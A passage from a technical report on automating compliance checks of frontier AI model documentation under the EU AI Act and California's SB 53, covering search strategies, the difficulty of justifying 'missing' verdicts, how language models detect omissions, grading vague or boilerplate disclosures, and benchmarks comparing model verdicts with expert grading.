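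| What the model received | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole PDF | 52.2%; 80,000 tokens | 41.4%; 150,000 tokens |
| All the text, with its layout preserved | 48.0%; 27,000 tokens | 58.2%; 61,000 tokens |
| Five pages found by searching page images | 50.8%; 7,600 tokens | 64.4%; 7,400 tokens |
| Outline and six tools, as an agent | 62.5%; 20,000 tokens | 65.9%; 21,000 tokens |

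The whole-PDF score on LongDocURL is low mainly because many requests exceeded the provider's size limit and failed. Whole-PDF accuracy was 43 points lower on documents of 125 to 150 pages, a length that some system cards reach, than on documents of 50 to 75 pages. Splitting documents across several requests did not recover any of the lost accuracy. Search and agent scores varied by no more than 5 points across all lengths. A checker needs to report a failed request as a failure, because treating an empty response as "no evidence found" turns a technical fault into a finding against the developer.

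The agent needs a capable model. With the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, it scored lower on MMLongBench-Doc than simply reading the full document did. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) reports that studies of search and full reading reach contradictory conclusions. It also cites evidence that letting a model navigate a collection works better than plain search when the collection covers one subject and has a clear structure, which describes a system card fairly well.

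Tables need separate attention because a developer may give its training compute or test results only in a table. In Ak and colleagues' tests, page images worked better than extracted text for most kinds of evidence, but on MMLongBench-Doc, text that kept the rows and columns worked better for tables. Plain extraction can separate a number from its column heading, so the checker can't tell what the number measures.

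Search can also return the right kind of passage from the wrong document. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched a pool of 362 non-disclosure agreements, which are nearly identical apart from names and a few terms. More than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement. Adding a summary of the source document, about 150 characters long, to every passage roughly halved such errors across four sets of legal documents. Generic summaries worked better than ones designed with legal experts.

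A developer's system cards for successive models are probably similar, so a search for the new model's energy use might return the previous model's figure. If the new card omits energy use, the checker would then wrongly mark it as present. The model under review is normally known in advance, so the checker can avoid many of these errors by searching only that model's documents and company-wide ones such as the framework.

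Links are easy to overlook. A transparency report may cover restrictions on use with just a link to a usage policy. The checker has to open the link and save a copy of the policy, because the page may change later.

### Why "missing" is the harder verdict

A checker can show that a disclosure is present by citing one passage, which readers can look up. A "missing" verdict is justified only if the checker had every relevant document, read each one in full and understood it.

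Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state this condition formally. Let S(q) be the scope of the question, meaning everything it asks about, and S(E) the scope that the evidence covers. If the evidence contains no support for a "yes", the answer "no" is justified only when

- the evidence is complete for S(E), and
- S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that everything the question asks about lies within what the evidence covers.

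A checker that finds no relevant passage should answer "unknown" unless it has read every document that could contain one. Suppose the item is whether a developer has described its adversarial testing anywhere in its public documents. A checker that has read the whole system card and found no description can conclude that the card contains none, but not that the developer published none. If it has seen only five search results, it can't rule out a description in the card either.

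Min and colleagues tested whether three small language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, make this distinction. They wrote 2,500 pairs of examples. Within each pair, the question and the listed facts were the same, and only the completeness of the source changed. Without special instructions, the models gave an unjustified "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the answer was "unknown". When the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, this fell to between 12% and 28%.

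The models did worst when only the type of source, not the text, indicated that a list was partial. In the main tests they recognised at most 28% of such lists as incomplete. The problem also appeared with real lists of conference papers, where Claude Haiku 4.5 judged every complete list correctly but answered "unknown" for only 28% of the partial ones, even with the rule and step-by-step reasoning.

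Prompting for more caution mostly replaced one error with another. An instruction to prefer "unknown" cut Qwen3.5-9B's unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13%, but the model then withheld a justified "no" in 31% of cases, up from 13%. This matters for any checker that searches first, because search results cover only part of the document. The search program can track how much of the document it passed on, so it is safer for the program to control whether "missing" is an allowed answer.

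Search errors can make many of a checker's "missing" verdicts wrong. Ak and colleagues found that the top five pages included one with the evidence 70% of the time on average for keyword search, 82% for text search with a reranker and 91% for the best image search. Suppose a developer's documents cover 90 of 100 items and the search succeeds 91% of the time. The checker will report the 10 absent items as missing, along with about 8 that are present, so 8 of its 18 "missing" verdicts will be wrong. At 82%, 16 of 26 will be wrong. The more complete the documentation, the larger the share of "missing" verdicts that come from failed searches.

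### Four causes of an apparent gap

When a checker finds nothing for an item, there are four possible explanations, and each calls for a different report.

| Cause | Example | What points to it | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text is not there | A framework has no criteria for substantial modification | A full reading of every relevant document finds nothing | Missing |
| The search missed it | The compute figure is in an appendix table headed "Resources" | Another search or a full reading finds it | The verdict that the text deserves |
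| It is in a document the checker did not have | The energy figure is in a file that only authorities can request | A link, a cross-reference or the law's rules on who receives what | Not found in the documents supplied |
| The developer lawfully redacted it or kept it confidential | A framework leaves out details of how the company protects model weights | A redaction notice with a reason | Withheld, with the stated reason |

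Outsiders can't see the Annex XI file, so the strongest verdict they can reach about its contents is "not found in the documents supplied." SB 53's framework is public, so an outsider who has read all of a current copy and everything it links to can reasonably call an item missing. An outdated copy, like an absent document, can make an item seem missing when it isn't.

SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions, so a redaction should leave a trace in the document. If a passage is blacked out without explanation, the checker should report that separately, since it may breach this duty even if the redaction was lawful. Text extraction can drop black bars, so the checker should also look at images of the pages. It can't tell from an explanation alone whether a redaction was justified, because that would require the unredacted text. In the EU's Model Documentation Form, the closest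 equivalent is an "N/A" with an explanation.

### Whether language models notice omissions

Even with the right documents in full view, a model may not notice that something is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 language models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked which lines were gone. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and code changes, and averaged about 5,000 tokens. The score, called F1, is high only if a model names most of the deleted lines and few others. These are some of the results:

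| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A short program that compares the two texts line by line would get everything right. The three models that Fu and colleagues tested were much better at spotting additions than deletions. They scored about 99.5% when lines from Harry Potter were inserted into the poems, but between 30% and 74% on deleted lines.

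Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the pieces of text in front of it, because a deleted line leaves nothing to weigh. When they put a "missing line" marker at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since the markers also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader.

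These scores are now out of date, but studies from 2026 found the same pattern in newer models and on a more realistic task. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate AI-drafted notes of medical consultations and either removed a fact from each (293 cases) or added or altered one (202 cases). An OpenAI GPT model then judged the notes against the transcripts, using eight set-ups.

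The judge rated the flawed note below its accurate twin in 79% to 94% of cases with an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% of those with an omission (ties count half, so 50% is chance). In practice, a judge is given a single note without its twin. In that setting, the best set-up that kept false alarms below 10% flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the accurate ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same difference between additions and omissions. Rewording the prompt and taking votes helped little.

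Changing the task helped more. Fox and colleagues had a model list the important facts in the transcript, then check whether the note contained each one. A version that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with 2.7% false alarms, and named the missing fact. A version that used a single long prompt, with more room to reason, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms at about a tenth of the cost, but didn't name the fact. For facts graded critical, the version with separate steps caught 39.7% and the single prompt caught 58.9%.

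Giving the judge the list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from having the judge give a separate verdict on each fact. Checks against Annex XI and SB 53 can use this method because the law supplies the list. A checker should therefore be asked about one item at a time, never the open question "What is missing from this document?"

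The low detection rates may also overstate the difficulty for a legal check. The version with separate steps flagged a note only if a critical fact was missing. Including less important facts raised detection to 59.0%, but also flagged 35.7% of the accurate notes, because a good note leaves out minor facts. This is less of a problem with a statutory list, since the developer must provide every item on it unless a qualifier applies. Both versions also failed when the removed fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. In a documentation check, that other mention may well satisfy the item.

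*ContractEval* (2025), which is closer to checking a single item, measured how often models answered "no related clause" when a contract did contain one. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for GPT-4.1, but above 30% for a small Qwen3 model without reasoning. Gemma 3 4B had a rate of zero, but so would any model that always quotes something. These rates suggest that a good model with a specific question misses few relevant clauses, at least in contracts.

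Omissions are also hard to catch when one model reviews another's list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) planted errors in answer keys and found that models noticed extra entries six to seven times more often than missing ones. A reviewer can examine an extra entry directly but has to think of a missing one independently. Similarly, if the person drafting the checklist leaves out a requirement, a model that sees only the checklist will probably not notice, so the reviewer should go through the statute line by line instead.

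### Safeguards for each verdict

Searching again in different words is the simplest protection against wrongly reporting a gap. For training compute, the searches could use the law's wording ("floating-point operations"), the usual abbreviation ("FLOPs") and whatever terms the developer uses elsewhere. Changing the search method also helps. Three of Ak and colleagues' strongest systems succeeded on different questions, and choosing the best one for each question with hindsight would have added about 13 points. They found no reliable way to make that choice in advance. A documentation check can instead combine the results, because one genuine passage from any search rules out "missing".

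Items that still have no evidence should go to a full reading, which matters most when there may be a gap. *Beyond the Context Window* did something similar for general questions, sending 18% of them to full reading and answering the rest from search results. Accuracy on one test was 56.9%, compared with 58.4% when the model read everything, and the average cost fell from 8.2 to 2.4 cents per question.

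Every "present" verdict should come with an exact quotation, the document's name and the page. An ordinary program can then confirm that the words appear there, allowing for differences in spacing and hyphenation. This catches invented quotations and passages from the wrong model's card. It doesn't show that the passage answers the item, which a person or a second model still has to judge. Fox and colleagues' system also rechecked every fact it had marked absent, and changed the verdict to present only with a verified quotation.

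A "missing" verdict can't have a quotation, so it needs a log of what the checker read:

- the documents, with their versions and the dates on which the checker obtained them
- the pages it read in full, and any that failed to load or convert to text
- the search terms and methods
- the links it did not follow
- any redactions in relevant sections

The program should write this log from its own records. Min and colleagues had models describe the scope of the question and of the evidence before answering. When an answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the evidence's scope. A log written by the model could repeat that mistake and make an incomplete search look thorough.

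Suppose a log for the item on substantial modification shows that the checker read all 40 pages of the current framework but could not open a linked deployment policy. The checker should then report "not found in the framework; deployment policy not read". If someone later opens the policy and finds no criteria there either, the verdict can change to "missing".

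## Telling an adequate disclosure from a vague or boilerplate one

Once a checker has found a relevant passage, it has to judge whether the passage gives the required information. Suppose a framework includes the sentence "We maintain robust processes for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents." A checker that only looks for text relevant to SB 53's eighth element will pass this sentence because it repeats the statute's words, even though it doesn't explain how the developer identifies incidents or responds to them.

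### Vague text and boilerplate text

A disclosure is vague if it addresses the item but gives too little of the information the item asks for. It is boilerplate if almost any developer could truthfully publish it unchanged. The sentence about robust processes has both faults, but a disclosure can have one without the other. The first answer in the table below is the example in the *Model Documentation Form*, and the others are invented.

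| Item | Answer | Verdict | Boilerplate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | "A transformer architecture" | Adequate under the Form | Yes |
| Training compute | "3.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations" | Adequate | No |
| Energy used for training | "Our infrastructure team metered all three clusters throughout the run" | Vague | No |
| Applying mitigations | "We apply appropriate safeguards to the risks we identify" | Vague | Yes |
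| Provenance of training data | "We comply with all applicable laws" | Missing | Yes |

The architecture answer meets the Form's standard even though it fits almost every large language model. The energy answer is specific to one developer but lacks the figure. The provenance answer doesn't address the question, so its verdict is "missing" even though the developer wrote something in the box.

Boilerplate works better as a note beside the verdict than as a separate grade. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) rated AI disclosures in British companies' annual reports on a single scale of 1 (boilerplate), 2 (moderate) and 3 (substantive). That suits annual reports, which have no fixed list of AI facts to supply. On a statutory checklist, the same scale would give the lowest grade to "a transformer architecture", even if that phrase supplied the required fact.

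Vagueness can be defined more exactly for items with a fixed set of answers. A disclosure is adequate if it leaves only one answer open, and vague if it leaves several. For example, the Form lists eight ranges for parameter counts. "More than 100 billion parameters" leaves three of them open, so it is vague. "Between 100 and 500 billion" leaves one, which is enough for a downstream company but still vague for the AI Office, which needs a more exact figure. Narrative items have no such set of answers, so the checker has to judge the disclosure on each point the item lists.

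### Four tests

These questions help to apply the definitions:

1. Does the text rule anything out? If two developers with clearly different practices could both truthfully write it, it doesn't settle the point on which they differ.
2. Could almost any other developer truthfully publish it with only the names changed?
3. Does it name a number, a method, a person or team responsible, or a trigger for action, where the item calls for one?
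4. Does it describe what this developer does, or only what someone ought to do?

The test of what a text rules out follows from the definition of vagueness, so it should count the most. A checker can apply it by trying to describe two incompatible practices that both fit the text. For example, "We repeat our safety tests when a model changes significantly" could be true both of a developer that repeats them after every round of fine-tuning and of one that repeats them only after training a new model from scratch. The two practices must differ on something the item asks about, because a language model can always think of some detail that a text leaves open, such as the day of the week on which the tests run, and would otherwise call everything vague.

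One test for boilerplate is whether other developers could truthfully publish the same passage. Any company could copy the sentence "We did not train on user data", but it isn't boilerplate by this test, because it would be false for many of them. A program can help by comparing the passage with other developers' documents, but similar wording alone is weak evidence of boilerplate, since companies that fill in the same form will produce similar answers.

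A check for names and numbers is easy to automate, but irrelevant detail can easily satisfy it. For example, Jaworski and Sutton's scale counts "named systems" towards a substantive rating. Of the 2025 reports that mentioned an AI supplier, 64.5% got that rating, compared with 10.4% of those that mentioned an AI risk. Jaworski and Sutton point out that mentioning a supplier usually means naming one, so the text meets the criterion almost automatically. A checker should count a name or number only if it answers the question being checked.

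The test about who acts draws on research into greenwashing, or making a company look greener than it is. *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (2025) classes a statement as "indeterminate" if it has no clear actor or hedges without assurance of follow-through. It also gives this label to a bare list of responsibilities, such as "the board is responsible for corporate governance". A sentence like that would be a weak answer to SB 53's ninth element, on internal governance.

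Current models can fail to distinguish a company's own commitment from a general statement. One test passage in *ESGPT* (2026) summarised a United Nations report on what limiting global warming would require. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three other models all classed it as about climate commitments and actions, although the company had promised nothing in it. In another passage, a company described how it trains and examines staff in safety-sensitive jobs. This was a commitment according to the reference label, but GPT-5.1 and three other general models did not class it as one, apparently because the passage contained no explicit promise. These two hand-picked cases don't show how often such errors occur, but they suggest that models rely on the vocabulary of commitment, which is common in boilerplate.

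A checker also shouldn't assume that missing information was disclosed. *ESGPT* describes how SusGen-GPT, a model specialised in sustainability reports, summarised a 2016 report by the oil company Petrobras. The summary stated that the company disclosed three categories of greenhouse gas emissions, then added that there were no explicit data for the third. It also stated that a programme against corruption "likely includes climate-related risks". A checker that made similar assumptions would count a general governance chapter as evidence for many SB 53 elements that the chapter doesn't address.

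### How much detail the EU requires

Annex XI requires a "general description" of basic facts about the model, then a "detailed description" of the same elements, along with information on how the developer built the model. Section 2 also requires detailed descriptions, but the annex doesn't define "detailed".

The Form gives developers much more guidance. Besides its significant figures, ranges and recommended lengths, it includes a sample answer for the training process. In the sample, the developer starts from random weights and uses a named optimisation method, Adam. It trains the model to predict the next word in one pass over a large body of text, then makes ten passes over data on human preferences. The sample names methods and stages but not the reasons for choosing them, which go in a separate entry. Many developers could have written most of the sample, so a checker that used it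 as a benchmark would accept fairly modest answers.

The Form also asks only for a "general description" of several things that Annex XI wants in detail, including the design of the model and of its training. For the model's design, the aim is to give "basic insight". A vague answer can therefore be read in two ways:

- On a strict reading, it breaches the Act. "Detailed" has to mean something, and the Code of Practice can't lower a standard that the legislature set.
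- On a lenient reading, brief answers are enough. Section 1 of the annex adjusts its demands to the model's size and risk, and the recommended lengths in the Form indicate what its drafters thought reasonable.

The lenient reading is fairly persuasive where the Form has an entry and the developer has followed it. It is much weaker for Section 2, because the Form has no entries for that section and the section applies to developers of the riskiest models. If a developer described its adversarial testing only as "we conducted extensive red teaming", that would be hard to defend as a detailed description.

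A developer faces more risk once the Commission asks a specific question, because an incomplete reply can itself lead to a fine. A reply that addresses the question but leaves out the substance could well count as incomplete.

Article 53 requires the public summary of training content to be "sufficiently detailed". Recital 107, in the Act's preamble, describes the summary as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and gives its purpose as helping people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. This suggests testing whether a rights holder could use the summary to decide if their work might be in the training data. "We used publicly available web data" would fail this test, even though it is true and relevant. A similar test can be applied to Annex XII, based on whether a downstream company could act on the information.

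### How much detail SB 53 requires

SB 53, in the copy on AGORA, requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each of the ten elements. The statute doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. Whether a vague description breaches the law depends mainly on how much weight a court would give to the rest of the statute.

There are good arguments that SB 53 requires a developer's framework to be specific. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a promise to act responsibly isn't a protocol. A large developer must also implement its framework and comply with it, a duty that would have no effect if the framework were too vague to violate. The law requires developers to explain their redactions, but they would never need to redact anything if they could simply write vaguely. In its findings, the legislature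 also called for "standardized, and objective reporting".

The opposite reading starts from the verb "approaches" in the framework requirement. The legislature listed exact contents for the transparency report, such as the release date and supported languages, so it could have required specific facts in the framework too. It left developers to define their own risk thresholds, and it encourages but does not require transparency reports that match the industry's best practices. A court might also hesitate to penalize a developer for breaching a standard of detail that the law doesn't state. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* grades the statute itself against a set of governance principles and finds that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", which supports a modest view of what the law demands.

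Australia's Modern Slavery Act uses similar wording. It requires companies to "describe" their risks of modern slavery and the actions they take to address them, according to *AIMS.au* (2025), a data set of company statements under that law. *AIMSCheck* (2025), a tool for checking such statements, is meant to filter out "vague assertions that lack substantive actions", so an empty description would not count. Researchers chose this standard for their tool, and it wouldn't bind a Californian court.

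The strict reading seems more convincing when text is both vague and boilerplate, because such text arguably describes no approach at all. The lenient reading is more convincing when a developer gives a real but thin account of its own practice. Flagging boilerplate separately would therefore help a lawyer decide which vague answers to pursue first. In both cases, the checker should still label the answer "vague" rather than "non-compliant".

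The transparency report raises the same question to a lesser degree. Its plain facts are either present or missing, but large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. A summary can be short, but most readers would consider "Our assessments found that risks were acceptable" vague because it doesn't state which risks the developer assessed or what it measured.

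### Three invented answers to one item

Here are three invented answers to the item in SB 53's sixth element on how a developer decides that a model is substantially modified:

- Developer A: "We regularly evaluate our models and update our public documentation whenever significant changes make this appropriate."
- Developer B: "Our Model Assurance team decides whether an update is a substantial modification. It first runs 14 biology and cybersecurity tests on the updated model, which takes about 3,000 GPU-hours."
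- Developer C: "An update is a substantial modification if it uses more than 5% of the original training compute, or if it raises the score on any of our dangerous-capability tests by more than 10 points. The head of safety evaluation decides unclear cases."

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules anything out? | Almost nothing | Yes, but not on when an update qualifies | Yes |
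| Could another developer publish it? | Almost any | Few | Few |
| Names | Nothing | A team, tests and two numbers | Two thresholds and a person responsible |
| Verdict | Vague, with a boilerplate note | Vague | Adequate |

One way to check these verdicts is to apply each developer's answer to a hypothetical update, such as fine-tuning that uses 2% of the original compute and raises a cybersecurity score by 12 points. Developer C's rule would require a new report. Developer B's answer shows who would decide and on what evidence, but not what they would decide. Developer A's answer would allow it to publish a report or not.

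Developer B is the hardest to grade. A lawyer could argue that naming the team and the tests is enough to describe how the company approaches the decision, which would make the answer adequate. The instructions to the checker should therefore specify whether this item needs a criterion or only a process. Otherwise the interpretation will be left to the model and may vary between developers.

Developer C's thresholds may be badly chosen, and the company may ignore them. "Adequate" means only that it has stated them.

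### The AI Transparency Atlas

The *AI Transparency Atlas* by Mamirov and colleagues comes closest to an automated check of this kind on real AI documentation. It grades each topic with one of three labels:

- Detailed: "Substantive, specific, and actionable information"
- Mentioned: present, but superficial or vague
- Absent: no relevant information found

These correspond roughly to adequate, vague and missing. Boilerplate has no label and would presumably count as Mentioned.

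For each topic, the program writes search queries and uses Perplexity's commercial search service to collect passages from model cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label the evidence independently, and the majority label is used. The documented model's overall score is a weighted sum of these labels. Safety evaluation makes up 25% of the score, catastrophic and other critical risks 20%, training data 15%, and energy use only 1%.

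Mamirov and colleagues ran this on 50 models, including vision models and both open and closed models, for less than $3 in total. They say the framework has 23 subsections, although their table lists 36. On either count, each judgement cost less than a third of a cent, so price is no obstacle to checking every new model this way.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The topics with the most lost points were deceptive behaviour (148 points), hallucinations (124) and child-safety evaluations (116). Each is worth four points per model, or 200 across all 50, so the models lost between 58% and 74% of the available points. Some of these gaps may not be real omissions. There is no label for "not applicable", and a model that only classifies images has little to report about deception.

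An analysis of 100 model cards from Hugging Face used the same labels. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. A check that recorded only whether a topic was present would not have detected the superficial coverage.

The main weakness is that Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison of the program's labels with human judgements. They describe the pipeline as validated because it ran on many types of model, which shows that it runs but not that its labels are right. They also don't name the three language models. Voting reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if all three models label confident prose as detailed. With three labels, each model can also choose a different one, and Mamirov and colleagues give no rule for that case.

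The paper responds to the worry that developers might write documentation to score well by arguing that superficial text scores lower than detailed text. This defence is reasonable only if the models can reliably tell the two apart, which the paper did not test.

The 80% scores also don't measure compliance with the duties for general-purpose models. The framework draws on Annex IV of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, and on a Stanford University transparency index. Mamirov and colleagues chose the weights. The framework has an entry for the hardware used but none for the amount of training compute, which Annex XI requires.

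### A human-scored framework for training-data summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) used human graders in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They divided the AI Office's template for the public training summary into 242 questions, which they call metrics. For example, the developer's name and contact details have separate metrics, although the template puts both in one field.

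An evaluator scores each metric 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is insufficient, then weights the scores by importance. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score. The calculation leaves out conditional questions that don't apply, so a developer that used no synthetic data loses no points for leaving the fields about it empty.

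In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for the summaries that the EU AI Act requires and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from other developers, and a similar document for Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as the required summary. None of the five covered a leading frontier model.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main problems |
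| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant information |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Refers readers to outside papers for its data sources |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company itself; no version information |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | A missing field on synthetic data; hard to save a copy |
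| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Sparse answers and missing sections |

Phi-4's document gives a boilerplate answer to the question of whether Microsoft trained the model on public data: "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Almost any company could publish this sentence under its own name, and it doesn't answer the question. If nothing else in the document answered it, the right verdict would be "missing", with a note that the response is boilerplate.

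The same document also shows that averages can hide gaps and that a tidy format is little evidence of adequate content. It scored 87% for transparency, the same as Apertus, in the category that covers the document as a whole, including its metadata and structure. But it scored only 3.7% for public data sources and zero for scraped data.

Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that go beyond the legal minimum. A summary that meets only that minimum loses points, so the scores don't measure legal compliance. A score of 0 can mean that the information is absent or that it is too obscure to use. Anyone testing a checker against these scores would first have to separate the two cases.

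One person scored each summary and a second then reviewed the scores with them. They recorded no disagreements, but two people scoring separately might have disagreed. Blankvoort and colleagues found the template's narrative fields hard to assess consistently and recommend that the AI Office provide more structured questions and a guide to what each field should contain. Such a guide would also help an automated checker.

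### How well language models detect vagueness

Several experiments have measured how well language models tell adequate disclosures from vague or boilerplate ones in corporate sustainability reports. None used documentation for frontier models, and the main results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model far behind current ones.

Seki, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Promise*, collected passages from companies' reports on environmental, social and governance matters in five languages. Annotators marked whether each passage contained a promise, whether it gave evidence that the company was acting on it, and whether that evidence was clear, not clear or misleading. GPT-4o then did the same, either with instructions alone or with the six most similar labelled examples as well. These are its F1 scores on the English passages, where 1 is perfect:

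| Question | Instructions only | With six examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the passage contain a promise? | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Is there evidence of action? | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Is the evidence clear? | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| When could a reader verify the promise? | 0.64 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o was good at detecting promises but poor at judging whether the company had backed them up clearly, and the pattern was the same in French and Japanese. The Korean clarity score was 0.94 with examples, but about 95% of the Korean labels were "clear", so a model that always answered "clear" would also have done well. The English score may be too low because its labels were also unbalanced. Only 4 of the 105 English passages with a clarity label were "misleading", and mistakes on those four would lower the score sharply if it gives all three labels equal weight.

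*SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used a larger version of the data. A team that trained a much smaller language model on the task got the best English clarity score, 0.67. The baseline used the same method as *ML-Promise* but scored 0.64, compared with 0.47 in that paper. The competition's English data had an extra label for passages without any evidence. These passages made up 45% of the total, and the label was probably easier to assign than the others. A checker's accuracy can therefore look much better if its test contains many plainly missing items, so accuracy on vague items should be reported separately.

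People also find the distinction hard. The survey *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025) describes a study in which annotators labelled climate statements as specific or unspecific. Their agreement was only 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model's score against such unreliable labels means little. The annotators in *ML-Promise* agreed much more about clarity, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.80 depending on the language. They judged whether particular evidence supported a particular promise, rather than whether a sentence was specific in general. The two studies used different texts and statistics, but the contrast suggests that vagueness is easier to judge against a definite question, such as a checklist item.

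Research on companies' AI disclosures has mostly left this step unchecked. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that American companies often describe AI risks in vague or boilerplate terms in their annual filings, but had no systematic way to measure how often. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had people review a language model's findings on which AI risks 200 large companies acknowledge. The study counted an acknowledgement even if the company described no response to the risk, so its results show which risks companies mention, not how much detail they give.

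Jaworski and Sutton used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rate how detailed disclosures were. Of the 2025 reports that mentioned an AI risk, about 11% fell in the boilerplate band, 78.5% in the moderate band and 10.4% in the substantive band. They compared the model's basic labels, such as "risk" and "adoption", with human labels on 474 passages, but report no such comparison for the ratings of detail. They acknowledge that the boundary between moderate and substantive is subjective. A checker that gave almost four-fifths of documents the same middle grade would do little to help a regulator decide which to examine first.

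They also gave each report the rating that most of its passages received. For a legal item, the checker should instead combine everything the documents contain on the point. If a framework mentions incident response in ten vague sentences but sets out the full procedure in an appendix, the appendix makes the disclosure adequate.

In *ML-Promise*, adding examples raised the clarity scores in all five languages, though usually by only two to six points out of 100. A checker could likewise use a few graded answers for each item as examples, like those of Developers A, B and C. It should also have to identify what a vague answer leaves open. If it reports "Vague: gives no criterion for when an update counts as a substantial modification", a reader can check that claim against the text, and the developer can respond by supplying the criterion.

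## How closely model verdicts match those of experts

Researchers test whether a checker's verdicts can be trusted by having experts and the model grade the same documents and comparing the results. Three published comparisons come close to checking frontier documentation, but they use either documentation for high-risk AI systems or short model cards, and none covers Annex XI, Annex XII or SB 53.

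### A benchmark of 120 excerpts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 120 excerpts of technical documentation. The excerpts are synthetic, because developers have published little or no real documentation of this kind. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote them in three steps. It invented a high-risk system, such as a credit scorer or an exam monitor, drafted a profile of how that system might comply with or breach one article of the AI Act, and then wrote the documentation section covering that article as if it were the developer. There were three profiles for each combination of eight intended uses and five articles. A third of the profiles were meant to show compliance and the rest a breach.

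The five articles cover risk management (Article 9), data governance (10), record keeping (12), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). Two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student did the grading. Three of them read each excerpt, scored the probability that the system complied with the article from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and gave a written reason. They also scored how realistic the excerpt was, and the median was 4 out of 5.

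Each model received the same excerpt, system description and article as the experts, with nearly the same instructions. Marino and colleagues then compared its score with the median of the three expert scores:

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average difference from experts | Average size of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 | 0.450 |
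| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.150 | 0.600 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.492 | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.108 | 0.625 |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.192 | 0.658 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.258 | 0.692 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 | 0.775 |

Rank correlation measures whether the model puts the excerpts in the same order as the experts, from least to most compliant. The last two columns are in points on the five-point scale, and a plus sign means the model rated the excerpts as more compliant than the experts did.

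Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median expert score for 72 of the 120 excerpts, was one point off for 41, and was further off for only 7. Training on legal text didn't guarantee good results. Saul-54B, an open model specialised in law, reached a weighted kappa of 0.596, and its smaller version reached only 0.183.

### What weighted kappa measures

Plain accuracy treats every mistake alike and gives credit for lucky guesses. Weighted kappa corrects both faults. For a scale with numbered grades, the version that Marino and colleagues used is

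κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

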